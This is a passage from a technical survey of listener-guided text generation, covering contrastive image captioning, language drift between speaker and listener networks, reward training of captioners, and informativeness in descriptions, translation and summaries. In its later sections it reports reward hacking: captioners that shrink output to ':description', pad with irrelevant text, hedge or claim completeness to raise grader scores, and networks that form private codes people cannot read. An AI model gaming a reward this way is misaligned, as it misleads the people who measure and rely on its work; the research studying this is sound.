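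A captioner that worked word by word improved only from 57.6% to 60.6% with a listener. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues suggest that characters let the listener influence the caption at more points, but their comparison is unclear because the word version used greedy search and a listener weight of 1, while the character version used a beam of ten. With greedy search, the character version scored 61.2%, only 0.6 points above the word version.

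### Whole captions or single steps

Like the chatbot reranker, this one can choose only among the texts that the base speaker offers. To see how much that matters, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues looked at the cases where the listener turned a failure into a success. In 66% of them, the successful caption was not among the ordinary captioner's 50 most probable, so a reranker with that list could not have produced it. This probably overstates the limitation, because some other caption on the list might have worked just as well, and because Andreas and Klein drew their captions at random instead of taking the top 50. But the bird results also suggest that the limitation matters, and it gets worse for longer texts, since a fixed number of samples covers a smaller share of the possible texts.

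Steering each step also has a weakness, because the word that looks best now may not lead to the best caption. Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics*, describe a game with a red dress, a blue dress and a red hat, where the only possible descriptions are "dress", "red dress" and "red object". To identify the red dress, a speaker who compares whole descriptions says "red dress" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A speaker who chooses word by word starts with "red" 57% of the time, but that share is divided between "red dress" (38%) and "red object", so plain "dress" is the most likely description at 43%. Taking the best word at each step would still produce "red dress", but a search for the most probable complete description would return "dress", which fits both dresses.

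The same paper proves that a literal listener who hears a description produced by greedy steering is at least as likely to find the target as one who guesses. This guarantee is weak, and the paper leaves open how close greedy steering comes to the most informative description.

Steering also tends to add words. If the scene has a red dress and a blue hat, "dress" is enough. With a penalty of 1 per word, a model speaker that compares whole descriptions says "dress" 73% of the time. A word-by-word speaker of English splits evenly between "dress" and "red dress", because either first word identifies the target and a speaker that starts with "red" must go on to say a noun. In Spanish the noun comes first, so the word-by-word speaker can stop after "vestido", and it does so 73% of the time. Human speakers of English also add unnecessary colours more often than Spanish speakers do.

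The more serious risk is garbled text, which also affected the chatbots. Steering can produce a string that the captioner would never have started, and the captioner must then predict the next word from text unlike anything in its training. Suppose we add a garbled word to the two words in the bus example, with a probability of 0.001 for the target and 0.000001 for the distractor. At a strength of 0.7, the emitter-suppressor ratio p(target) / p(distractor)^0.7 is 0.76 for "double", 4.6 for "red" and 15.8 for the garbled word, which therefore scores highest. Under the Rational Speech Act speaker, the garbled word can never score above 0.001, because the listener's probability cannot exceed 1.

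That protection weakens as distractors are added. If a word fits every picture equally well, the listener gives the target a probability of 1/2 with two pictures and 1/10 with ten. At λ = 5, a word that identifies the target therefore gains a factor over a neutral word of up to 32 with two pictures and up to 100,000 with ten, which is enough to make some very unlikely strings competitive.

In *Decoding, Fast and Slow*, Zarrieß, Buschmeier and colleagues (2021) repeated the character-level experiment on 1,000 COCO photographs, with two distractors each, and measured the loss in caption quality. They also tested a mixed speaker, which uses the listener only to choose the first letter of each word and the captioner alone to generate the rest. CIDEr here measures overlap with ordinary human captions.

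| Speaker | Machine listener's accuracy | CIDEr | Different invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listener | 54.1% | 0.778 | 0 |
| Every character, λ = 1 | 63.1% | 0.704 | 3 |
| Every character, λ = 3 | 68.5% | 0.589 | 17 |
| Every character, λ = 5 | 70.4% | 0.481 | 72 |
| First letters only, λ = 5 | 66.9% | 0.606 | 8 |

At λ = 5, one caption read "two brown hornes grazing in a fenced grassy field". "Hornes" is not a word, and Zarrieß and colleagues note that details such as "grazing" and "fenced" were partly inaccurate. The captions also repeated words more often, which does not help identify a picture. Most of the gain in accuracy came at λ = 1, where the loss of quality was small. The mixed speaker at λ = 5 performs similarly to the full speaker at λ = 3, so its main advantage is that it needs much less computation.

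The amount of computation depends on the method and the number of pictures. The reranker writes 100 captions and computes one listener score for each. The emitter-suppressor method with one distractor runs the captioner twice per step for each partial caption in the beam. The character method runs it once per picture at each step, and it needs 23 steps to write "a red double decker bus", while a word-level captioner needs five. If ordinary captions already differ between the pictures, a reranker with enough samples is the safer choice. Steering the captioner as it writes is worth the risks when the ordinary captioner gives two pictures the same caption and keeps giving close variants of it.

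### Variety as a by-product

Steered captions also have a larger vocabulary. *Diversity as a By-Product* (Schüz, Han and Zarrieß, 2021) compared the listener methods with sampling, the usual remedy for monotonous output. All the methods used the same word-level captioner on COCO photographs. Each photograph had two distractors whose human captions resembled its own, and a separate image-retrieval network tried to pick the captioned photograph from the three.

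| Method | Different words used | Right photograph picked | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 929 | 68.4% | 0.988 |
| Beam search | 829 | 67.0% | 1.020 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 2,133 | 66.5% | 0.623 |
| Rational Speech Act speaker, λ = 5 | 1,356 | 82.0% | 0.797 |
| Emitter-suppressor, weight 1 | 1,619 | 85.7% | 0.727 |
| Emitter-suppressor, weight 2.3 | 2,225 | 89.9% | 0.371 |
| People | 3,704 | 67.0% | |

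Sampling more than doubled the vocabulary but did not help the network find the photograph. At moderate weights, the listener methods widened the vocabulary less, but the extra words helped the network find the photograph. Where greedy search gave "a desk with a laptop and a desktop computer", the Rational Speech Act speaker gave "an office cubicle with multiple computers and monitors". Its share of adjectives was 7.9%, compared with 3.9% for greedy search and 7.3% for human captions. The emitter-suppressor method at its highest weight reached 14.1% but produced more ungrammatical sentences.

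Human captions identified the photograph no better than greedy ones, which is unsurprising because their writers had not seen the distractors. The falling CIDEr scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. CIDEr measures resemblance to captions written for a single photograph, so a contrastive caption scores lower for mentioning the cubicle as well as for being badly written. Sampling lowered CIDEr about as much as the listener methods did, but did not improve accuracy.

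Schüz and colleagues argue that variety should result from a speaker's goals and need not be a goal itself. Their evidence supports this for variety across a collection of photographs. In *RONA*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Anantha Ramakrishnan and Lee (2025) pursue variety directly, without a listener. They prompt large multimodal models to vary how a caption relates to its picture, and report more diverse captions than the same kind of model gives without the method. The listener methods don't offer this choice of captions, because they search for the best-scoring caption without randomness and so give the same photograph with the same distractors the same caption every time.

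## Captions that machines understand and people do not

Most of the accuracy figures for steered captions come from a machine listener, which is cheaper to use than human evaluators. But a network can pick the right picture from a caption that gives a reader very little information. Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023), in *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*, tested the same kinds of captions on a network and on people, and the two disagreed most about the captions generated with the most weight on informativity.

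### Ten similar pictures

Fried and colleagues used ImageCoDe, a collection of sets of ten very similar pictures. People wrote captions to single out one picture in a set, and the collection kept only captions that led other people to the right one. Some sets are frames from a single video, and these were too hard for the networks, so the experiment used only the sets of still pictures.

Earlier methods that steer a captioner word by word take their listener from the captioner itself, so the listener shares whatever the captioner gets wrong. Fried and colleagues used a separate listener, CLIP. This network learned from 400 million pictures and accompanying texts to place a matching picture and text close together in a space of numerical vectors. If c(i, u) is the similarity between picture i and the caption so far, u, the listener's probability for picture i is

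L(i | u) = exp(c(i, u)) / Σ exp(c(i′, u))

where the sum runs over the ten pictures. Each possible next word then scores

S0(word | target, caption so far)^(1−λ) × L(target | u)^λ

Dividing both exponents by 1 − λ gives a listener weight of λ/(1 − λ), as with the chatbots. Running CLIP on every word in the vocabulary would take too long, so at each step the captioner proposes 256 continuations and the search keeps the 16 with the best combined scores. In one set of library photographs, the ordinary caption was "A bookshelf full of books in a library", and with the CLIP listener it became "A wall of books in a library blurred by lights".

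Because a caption fitted to CLIP's quirks would score well with CLIP, Fried and colleagues evaluated captions with a different network, ALBEF, which they had fine-tuned on ImageCoDe's human captions. They also had people evaluate captions for 100 sets of pictures. Three people read each caption, picked a picture and rated the caption's fluency from 1 to 5.

They first set each method's informativity weight to the value that gave ALBEF the highest accuracy on a separate group of sets. They then reran the two older methods with weights chosen to make their captions about as fluent, as measured by the language model GPT-2, as those written with the CLIP listener. These runs are labeled "held back" in the table. Random guessing would score 10%.

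| Captions | ALBEF's accuracy | People's accuracy | Fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioner | 54.2% | 48.7% | 4.80 |
| Rational Speech Act speaker | 64.3% | 50.7% | 2.87 |
| Emitter-suppressor | 77.5% | 54.0% | 3.59 |
| CLIP listener | 77.3% | 65.7% | 4.07 |
| Rational Speech Act speaker, held back | 62.9% | 53.3% | 4.23 |
| Emitter-suppressor, held back | 73.2% | 63.7% | 4.54 |
| Written by people | 74.2% | 81.7% | 4.76 |

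At full strength, ALBEF scored higher with emitter-suppressor captions than with human ones, while people scored 28 points lower. Compared with the ordinary captioner's output, these captions raised ALBEF's score by 23 points and people's by only 5. Their average perplexity under GPT-2 was 4,094, compared with 99 for ordinary captions and 138 for human ones.

Limiting the weight lowered the emitter-suppressor method's score by 4 points with ALBEF and raised it by almost 10 points with people. Someone who saw only the ALBEF score would have chosen the setting that worked worse for people.

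The CLIP listener leads the held-back emitter-suppressor by only 2 points, and with 300 judgments per method, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points. The emitter-suppressor captions were also more fluent. The separate listener's clearest advantage is that automatic tuning led to a usable weight, while the older methods also needed a fluency limit.

Fried and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. When CLIP only reranked finished captions, ALBEF's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.4%. When the listener scored captions only on how well they fit the target, ignoring the other nine pictures, accuracy fell to 57.5%, about 3 points above the ordinary captioner's. Both figures come from ALBEF, so they don't show how much human readers' accuracy would have fallen.

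### How a good listener misleads a speaker

A machine listener can be accurate on nearly every caption and still cause the search to choose a bad one. Suppose a captioner has three possible captions for one picture in a set of ten. The second column gives each caption's probability relative to the plain one. The score is this relative probability times the machine listener's probability raised to the power λ.

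| Caption | Probability under the captioner | Machine listener | People | Highest score when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 50% | 50% | below 5 |
| Specific | 0.1 | 80% | 80% | between 5 and 40 |
| Garbled | 0.0001 | 95% | 10% | above 40 |

The machine listener and people agree exactly about the first two captions. Strings like the third may be so rare in ordinary text that a test on thousands of normal captions would include none of them, and the listener would appear to make no errors. But the search picks the caption with the highest score, so it tends to find captions whose scores the listener's errors have raised. Tuning λ by the machine's success makes the problem worse, because it favours a caption with 95% success over one with 80%.

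This is usually called language drift, or codebooking, because the speaker and the machine listener in effect share a code. An independent judge detects the drift only if it makes different errors from the listener that guided the captions. ALBEF differed from the captioner in design and training, yet it still found the right picture for most of the garbled emitter-suppressor captions. Fried and colleagues suggest that poor grammar hinders people much more than it hinders networks. If so, many networks share this insensitivity to grammar, and replacing one with another won't remove it. A fluency limit instead keeps the search away from strings that no reader would expect.

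ALBEF's accuracy rose and fell with people's, except on the two sets of garbled captions and the human captions. ALBEF was less accurate than people on the human captions, possibly because those captions are long and grammatically complex.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

Networks and people can misread each other's captions even when no listener has influenced the wording. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) tested this on ImageCoDe's video frames. The captioner ClipCap described the target frame without access to the other nine, and CLIP then tried to find the frame from the caption. CLIP succeeded with 27.9% of ClipCap's captions and only 17.4% of the human ones, although the human writers had seen all ten frames and had tried to distinguish the target.

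Dessì and colleagues asked people to do the same task for 1,044 of the captions. They chose these items so that CLIP was right on exactly half of the machine captions.

| Reader | Human captions | Machine captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

People reading the machine captions did little better than guessing. The captions are plain, short English, such as "A picture of a kitchen with a bunch of televisions on it", so a fluency limit would not have excluded them. When Dessì and colleagues left only the target and two adjacent frames, CLIP still picked correctly 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, even though the captions look too vague to separate neighbouring frames. ClipCap also rarely gave a whole group of neighbouring frames the same caption. Some of its apparently arbitrary changes of wording may carry information that CLIP can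 use.

The shared code most likely arises because ClipCap uses CLIP's own image encoder. A quirk in how CLIP represents a frame could influence the caption and then help CLIP recognise the frame. Dessì and colleagues note that they tested only this one pair of networks. The experiment by Fried and colleagues had a different design and used still pictures. The gap for its ordinary captioner was much smaller, with the machine scoring 54.2% and people 48.7%.

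### Rewarding the captioner for a listener's success

Training on a listener's verdict, as White and colleagues did, can also teach a captioner to write more distinctive captions when it sees only one picture. Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, did this with the reward

reward = CIDEr − λ × listener's loss

The CIDEr term keeps the language readable. The listener is a fixed network that scores how well a caption matches a picture. Its loss compares the caption with a batch of 128 pictures and their captions:

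loss = [0.2 + s(I, c′) − s(I, c)]₊ + [0.2 + s(I′, c) − s(I, c)]₊

Here s is the match score, I is the picture and c is its new caption. I′ is the wrong picture that best matches c, c′ is the wrong caption that best matches I, and the subscript ₊ sets negative values to zero. The loss is therefore zero once the right pair scores at least 0.2 higher than every wrong one. Each training step samples a caption from the captioner and compares its reward with that of the captioner's greedy caption. The update makes the sampled caption more likely if its reward was higher, and less likely if it was lower.

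Luo and colleagues tested human readers on the 1,000 hard pairs of photographs that Vedantam and colleagues had assembled. The table shows how often at least four of five readers picked the right photograph. The machine column gives the accuracy of the listener that supplied the reward.

| Captions | People | Machine listener | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIDEr alone | 56.0% | 68.2% | 1.260 |
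| λ = 1 | 61.7% | 72.6% | 1.277 |
| λ = 10 | 64.6% | 79.8% | 1.143 |
| Emitter-suppressor | 56.9% | 75.8% | 0.766 |
| Written by people | 82.4% | 74.3% | |

The reward helped readers, and at λ = 1 it did not make the captions less similar to human ones. The trained captioner also outperformed the emitter-suppressor method, even though that method saw the distractor. At λ = 10 the captions worked better for the machine than human captions did, but people still found the human captions much more useful. Luo and colleagues noted that the captions were also less fluent at this weight. For a plane at sunset, λ = 1 gave "a plane flying in the sky with a sunset". The caption at λ = 10 began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset" and never mentioned the plane.

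They argued that the captioner had not overfitted to its listener, because a second, separately trained listener gave the λ = 10 captions almost the same score (79.1%). But the second listener had the same design as the first, and the ImageCoDe results show that even a judge with a different design can miss the problem.

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, dropped the comparison with human captions altogether. Their reward is log L(target | caption), with a fixed CLIP as the listener and 99 random pictures as distractors. They applied it to a ClipCap captioner that had learned from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures with the descriptions that web pages had attached to them. People then tried to pick each picture out of ten similar ones:

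- 36.2% succeeded with the captions from before this training.
- 42.8% succeeded with the original web captions.
- 47.6% succeeded with the captions from after the training.

The trained captions beat the human ones here because the human captions were poor at distinguishing the pictures. One web caption was "digital art selected for the #", and the ordinary captioner reproduced it exactly. After training, the caption for the same picture was "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". The adjectives most typical of the web captions included "new", "other" and "musical", while those of the trained captioner were nearly all colours. This is good evidence that a listener can remove generic wording that a captioner has copied from its training data, but it does not show that the trained captions would beat descriptions by people trying to distinguish the pictures.

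The new captions could help even when they were inaccurate. One wrongly described an avatar as a bird but mentioned its pink nose, which led readers to the right picture.

Dessì and colleagues saw no repetition or broken grammar, which they attribute to starting from a fluent captioner. The very small training steps probably helped too. They also made the game harder by including ten distractors that resembled the target. With a captioner first trained on COCO, this slightly improved CLIP's accuracy on COCO (from 84.8% to 85.2%) but reduced it on Conceptual Captions (from 83.6% to 82.0%). They suspect that the harder game teaches the captioner the quirks of one listener, and they suggest alternating between several.

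Stronger training on CLIP's score does make captions repetitive and ungrammatical. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) rewarded a captioner for the similarity that CLIP assigned to each picture and caption. The average number of repeated words per caption rose from 1.5 to 11.2, and CIDEr fell from 112.4 to 1.1 (on a scale 100 times that of Luo and colleagues). A captioner trained on a related reward described sheep "grazing in the background of the background area area of a country". CLIP's score depends mainly on which words are present and little on their order, so a string of relevant words can score higher than a sentence.

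One remedy is to correct the listener by retraining it. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) retrained CLIP's text component on artificially damaged captions to protect grammar. Moratelli and colleagues instead trained CLIP to reject the bad captions that their own captioner had learned to write. With the corrected listener, repeated words fell to 2.6 per caption and CIDEr recovered to 81.4. CLIP still matched captions to the right photograph 47.1% of the time, against 24.8% before any reward training. Using artificially damaged captions gave a CIDEr of only 41.2, presumably because the captioner was exploiting different errors. The tests used automatic scores, and with further training the captioner might learn to exploit new errors in the corrected listener.

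### Three kinds of drift

Drift can go further if the speaker and listener learn together, because each can adapt to the other. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) compared several ways of training a speaker on the clip-art scenes that Andreas and Klein used. The speaker described one of two similar scenes. The table shows how often the listener trained with it picked the right one, and how often people did.

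| Speaker | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioner | 77% | 78% |
| Trained from scratch on the game alone | 98% | 50% |
| Captioner trained further on the game | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the original captioner | 79% | 69% |
| Captioning and the game learned together | 94% | 71% |
| Fixed captioner with a learned reranker | 83% | 86% |

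A speaker with no knowledge of English invented a code that worked almost perfectly in the game but conveyed nothing to people. More worryingly, every method that used the game to change the captioner produced captions that were less useful to people than the ordinary captioner's.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift:

- Structural drift damages the grammar. One speaker wrote "it is camping camping", with many more repetitions.
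- Semantic drift leaves the sentence grammatical but changes what words refer to. One speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground.
- Pragmatic drift leaves the sentence grammatical and true, but the listener takes more from it than a person would. One speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures, and the listener still chose correctly.

A language model can detect the first kind by giving the sentence a low probability, and a captioner that looks at the picture can detect the second. The third is the hardest to measure, since nothing is wrong with the sentence. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target, which ensured that the captions were grammatical and true. When the speaker learned only which caption to choose, the machine listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%.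 When the image-processing parts of both networks could also adapt, the machine's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The fall is small, and with 400 judgments per speaker it is barely larger than chance variation would explain, but a private code between the networks would change people's success in the same direction.

The most successful defence was to leave the captioner unchanged. The reranker draws 20 captions from a fixed captioner and learns only to choose among them, so training it can't damage the captions' grammar.

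Lazaridou and colleagues found that a fixed listener, trained in advance on human captions that distinguished the scenes, helped less. When the captioner trained further on the game with this listener and the penalty, it reached 75% with people instead of 69%, still below the ordinary captioner's 78%. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) reviews other countermeasures, including supervised self-play, which combines the game with training on human examples.

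A reranker can miss the best caption, and on ImageCoDe it scored 12 points lower than steering. The ImageCoDe scores came from ALBEF, a vision-language model, but the reranker's success on the clip-art scenes was with human readers. None of these experiments compared the two approaches on the same pictures with human readers.

### Long captions and invented details

By 2025, captioners were large vision-language models that could write a page about one picture, and the listener had changed too. In *CapRL* (2025), the listener is a language model that cannot see the picture. It reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the picture, and the captioner's reward is the share of correct answers. A caption that mentions a red frisbee earns credit if one question asks for the frisbee's colour. This resembles the version of the Rational Speech Act model in which a speaker tries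 to help the listener answer a particular question.

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and compared it with rewards from models that grade captions directly. One grader gave short captions higher scores, and the captioner's output shrank to just ":description". Another gave long captions higher scores, and the captioner learned to write long passages that had little to do with the picture. Both are reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

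The question-answering reward worked better. In a test that also relied on answering questions from captions, a captioner with 3 billion parameters improved from 39.9% to 48.3%, matching one with 72 billion. Even this reward needs a limit on length, because a longer caption is more likely to contain an answer. Yang and colleagues therefore added a bonus that starts to shrink when a caption exceeds 2,048 tokens and reaches zero at 3,072.

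The remaining risk is invented detail. A model that reads only the caption has no way to check it, so a false statement costs nothing unless one of the questions happens to concern it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, express this with two fractions:

completeness = facts in both picture and caption / facts in the picture

correctness = facts in both picture and caption / facts in the caption

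The question-answering reward measures only completeness. Tang and colleagues report that late in training the reward kept rising while correctness fell. The drop was small for the finished *CapRL* captioner, which scored 66.9 for correctness against 67.8 for the model it started from. On other pictures, Yang and colleagues measured a small rise in correctness, from 79.3 to 80.5, while coverage of the picture's content rose from 59.3 to 73.7. Even if the error rate stays constant, a fuller caption contains more errors. If 80% of the statements are true, a caption with ten statements contains two false ones, and a caption with twenty contains four.

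Tang and colleagues added a second reward, based on a model that splits the caption into separate claims and checks each one against the picture. Used alone, this reward made the captioner leave things out, and the score on questions about text in pictures fell from 50.2% to 40.5%. With both rewards, the score rose to 55.3% and correctness improved slightly.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found the same trade-off with a grader that gives a single overall mark. Captions quickly became shorter and contained fewer invented details, but they also omitted more facts. Its own method compares the caption with a reference claim by claim and checks each difference against the picture. It also penalises hedging, since a captioner can avoid being wrong by writing "possibly" or "might be" everywhere. *VCap* (2026) also penalises captions that praise their own completeness with phrases such as "all elements have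 been described".

*Re³Cap* (August 2026) still describes training on such scores as highly susceptible to reward hacking, which it attributes to the scoring models' limited ability to capture how the parts of a scene combine. Its own check retrieves descriptions once with the picture and once with the caption, and treats any mismatch between the two results as a sign of invented details.

Some of this work still lacks strong independent testing. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview writes the reference captions for training, grades the captioner as it trains and counts its errors afterwards. People wrote the reference captions for the final test of 160 pictures, but they did not judge the new captions. If the captioner had learned to make errors that Gemini overlooks, the final count would probably not include them.

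## Descriptions and summaries that leave facts out

In a caption game, the other pictures serve as distractors. Many generators instead start from text, such as a database entry, a foreign sentence or a news article, and have no such alternatives. Their output is often underinformative, leaving out facts from the input. Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019) tried to fix this in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation* by giving these generators a listener too.

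One of their tasks starts from a list of facts about a restaurant. The list for Fitzbillies has seven: its name, type (coffee shop), food (English), price (cheap), rating (5 out of 5), area (riverside) and that it suits families. The ordinary generator wrote "Fitzbillies is a family friendly coffee shop located near the river." This is true but leaves out the food, price and rating.

### Two listeners for a list of facts

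One listener, the reconstructor, tries to recover the whole list. It is a separate network that reads a description and predicts the value of every attribute, and its probability for the list is the joint probability of all those predictions. The base speaker proposes candidate descriptions by beam search, and the system keeps the one with the highest score:

score(u) = S0(u | i)^(1−λ) × L(i | u)^λ

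This has the same form as the listener used for chatbots, with a list of facts in place of a message. Shen and colleagues set λ to 0.4, which is equivalent to a listener weight of 2/3 when the base speaker has weight 1.

Suppose food, price and rating each have six equally common values. If a description mentions all three, the reconstructor gives the right combination a probability close to 1. If it omits all three, that probability is 1/216. At a weight of 2/3, the fuller description gains a factor of 216^(2/3) = 36, so it scores higher unless the base speaker assigns it less than 1/36 the probability of the short one.

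The other listener only has to tell the true list from one constructed distractor. It is derived from the base speaker and works word by word, like the incremental captioners' listener. Shen and colleagues build the distractor by deleting every attribute the input has and filling in every attribute it lacks with the most common value in the training data. The Fitzbillies list lacks only a nearby landmark, so the distractor's only fact is that the place is near Burger King. Almost any fact about Fitzbillies is therefore better evidence for the true list. With either listener, the Fitzbillies description included all seven facts.

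BLEU, which measures overlap with human descriptions, rose from 66.52 for the base speaker to 68.60 with the reconstructor and 67.76 with the distractor. The reconstructor adds a network, and combining networks often improves scores regardless of what they compute, so Shen and colleagues also combined two base speakers. That pair scored 65.93, slightly below a single base speaker.

They also counted how often the output contained the exact wording of each fact. The reconstructor raised this coverage for all six types of fact they counted, and the distractor method raised it for four. The distractor can also target a single fact. If it matches the input in everything except the price, only words about the price help the listener tell the two apart.

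| Fact | Base speaker | Distractor that lacks only this fact |
|---|---|---|
| Suits families | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Type of place | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Food | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Price | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Area | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Rating | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The choice of distractor only loosely controls which facts a description mentions. Removing the food from the distractor made every description mention the food but lowered mentions of family-friendliness from 0.50 to 0.45. Removing family-friendliness raised mentions of the rating as much as removing the rating did. The count excludes paraphrases, so the true coverage is probably higher throughout.

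### Omissions that come from the data

No human readers judged these descriptions. The evidence is their overlap with human-written texts, and Shen and colleagues say that almost all the training texts include every fact. If so, a system that includes more facts is bound to score better, whether or not a reader would want the extra detail.

The texts are less complete than that. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a hand check of 50 texts, of which 30 matched their list of facts, 11 left something out and 9 added something. According to *The E2E Dataset* (2017), some omissions were deliberate, because the writers could skip attributes they thought unimportant. They often left out that the place is a restaurant, which is obvious once the text says that it serves French food. The error rate is lower when measured by fact. In *Semantic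 Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) ran an automatic check and found that omitted, added and wrong facts amounted to 11.49% of the facts in the test set and 17.69% in the training set. The objection to the scores is therefore mostly correct.

Dušek and colleagues also tested a simpler fix in the same study. They corrected the training lists to match what the writers had written. If a writer had skipped the price, the researchers deleted it from the list, so the generator no longer learned to skip prices. They then trained a different generator, TGen, with and without a reranker that works much like the reconstructor. The table shows the results on the original test set.

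| Training data | Reranker | Facts missed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 15.77% | 63.37 |
| Original | Yes | 4.11% | 66.41 |
| Corrected | No | 0.56% | 65.87 |
| Corrected | Yes | 0.02% | 66.24 |

The listener removed about three quarters of the omissions, and better data alone removed nearly all of them. In a hand check of 100 outputs from the reranked system, 22 facts were missing after training on the original data and none after training on the corrected data. So the generator was underinformative here because it had learned to reproduce the omissions in its training data. A listener can compensate for that, but it learns from the same incomplete texts. If writers often skip the price, the listener learns that a missing price is only weak evidence that the list has no price, and it penalises the omission less.

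BLEU scores barely reflect missing facts. The reranked system missed 4.11% of the facts with the original data and 0.02% with the corrected data, yet its BLEU score was slightly higher with the original data. Coverage checks were not new by 2019, since eight of the 20 main entries in the competition built on this dataset already reranked their outputs by how well they covered the input.

### Translations that merge two meanings

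Translation is another task that should preserve all of the source's meaning. "I cut my finger" and "I cut my finger off" were both translated into French as "Je me suis coupé le doigt", which can mean either. In *Lost in Machine Translation*, Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019) collected 500 pairs of different English sentences, each pair translated into a single German sentence by a neural translator. The most common differences lost were between nouns such as "mystery" and "secret" (56 pairs) and between tenses (54).

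The first version of their system translates a sentence so that readers can distinguish it from a supplied alternative. The ordinary system translated both "He is wearing glasses" and "He wears glasses" as "Er trägt eine Brille". When each sentence was supplied as the alternative to the other, the translations became "Er trägt jetzt eine Brille" (he is wearing glasses now) and "Er hat eine Brille" (he has glasses), respectively.

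In real translation, no alternative English sentence is supplied, so the second version uses a German-to-English translation model as its listener. The German sentence should let this model recover the original out of all possible English sentences. Because the model works only on complete sentences, the system takes the two most likely next words at each step, has the base speaker finish a sentence from each, and scores the two results by the probability of recovering the original. The listener's weight is 0.1.

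Cohn-Gordon and Goodman tested this on 750 news sentences. To measure how much meaning the German translations preserved, they had Google Translate turn them back into English and compared the result with the original. The BLEU score for this round trip rose from 43.35 with the ordinary system to 47.34 with the new one. BLEU against human German translations also rose, from 37.42 to 38.29, so the extra information did not reduce quality. For "Isolation keeps the world's eyes off Papua", the ordinary system wrote that isolation keeps the world away from Papua, while the new one kept the mention of eyes.

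These gains are modest, and both are in automatic scores. Requiring the listener to recover the exact English wording is also slightly too strict, because many of the 500 pairs differ in no way that matters, such as "She had taken a decision" and "She had made a decision". A good translation may render both sentences the same way, but this requirement rewards a translator for keeping them distinct.

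### What a summary should omit

Summaries are different because they are meant to leave out most of the input. Shen and colleagues tested both their listeners on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Their base system picks out the important sentences of an article and then rewrites each one more briefly, and the listener affects only the rewriting. The reconstructor is the rewriting model trained in reverse, so it predicts the original article sentence from the summary sentence. For the distractor, they used the previous sentence picked from the same article, which should push each summary sentence to add something new.

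ROUGE and METEOR both measure overlap with human summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest shared sequence of words.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 | 22.21 |
| Picked sentences, not rewritten | 38.93 | 18.23 | 35.90 | 24.66 |
| Base speaker | 40.88 | 17.80 | 38.54 | 20.38 |
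| With reconstructor | 41.23 | 18.07 | 38.76 | 20.57 |
| With distractor | 41.39 | 18.30 | 38.78 | 21.70 |

The ROUGE gains are 0.2 to 0.5 points. The largest gain is 1.3 points on METEOR, from the distractor. But the picked sentences with nothing cut get the best METEOR score, so summaries might gain just by keeping more words. Again, no human readers took part.

Reconstruction may help little here because it rewards the details that are hardest to guess, and these are often the least important. Suppose a summary of a court ruling has room for one more fact, and the listener has to identify the ruling among a million. "The appeal succeeded" is true of perhaps half of them, so it doubles the probability of the right one. The case number raises that probability a millionfold. The reward is the natural logarithm of the increase, so the case number gets 13.8 and the outcome 0.7, yet most readers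 want the outcome. This preference for hard-to-guess details did no harm with the restaurants because someone had already decided which facts belonged on the list. With the news articles, the sentence picker had made most of the choices before the listener had any influence.

Shen and colleagues recognise the risk of saying too much, which Grice's other Quantity maxim warns against, and suggest that later systems could learn a cost of communication. The theory also allows systems to target what the reader still needs to know, which is better than targeting the whole input. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) describes a speaker that does this when giving alerts in a time-critical task. It models what the listener already believes and plans a series of alerts under a fixed speaking budget. Saying less about a problem the listener can work out leaves time for one that needs explaining, and the predicted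 gain is largest for listeners who know the most. A reconstructor that starts with no knowledge of the situation would treat each of these omissions as a loss.

### Telling reviews apart

Some readers want a summary to show how a text differs from similar ones. An area chair at a scientific conference, for example, reads several reviews of each paper and has to find where the reviewers differ. In *GLIMPSE*, Darrin, Arous and colleagues (2024) treated this as a reference game in which the other reviews of the same paper are the distractors. The candidates are sentences copied from the reviews or short summaries generated by a standard summariser.

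The listener comes from the summariser's own probabilities, as it did for several captioners. Darrin and colleagues then alternate between speaker and listener several times, as in the full Rational Speech Act model. They derive two scores. One picks the candidate that the final speaker finds most probable for a review. The other, called uniqueness, measures how far the listener's probabilities are from an even split:

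uniqueness(s) = Σ L(d | s) × log [N × L(d | s)]

Here L(d | s) is the listener's probability for review d after reading candidate s, and the sum runs over the paper's N reviews. "This paper is well-written" fits most reviews, so it scores close to 0. With three reviews, a sentence that could come from only one of them scores log 3, or about 1.1.

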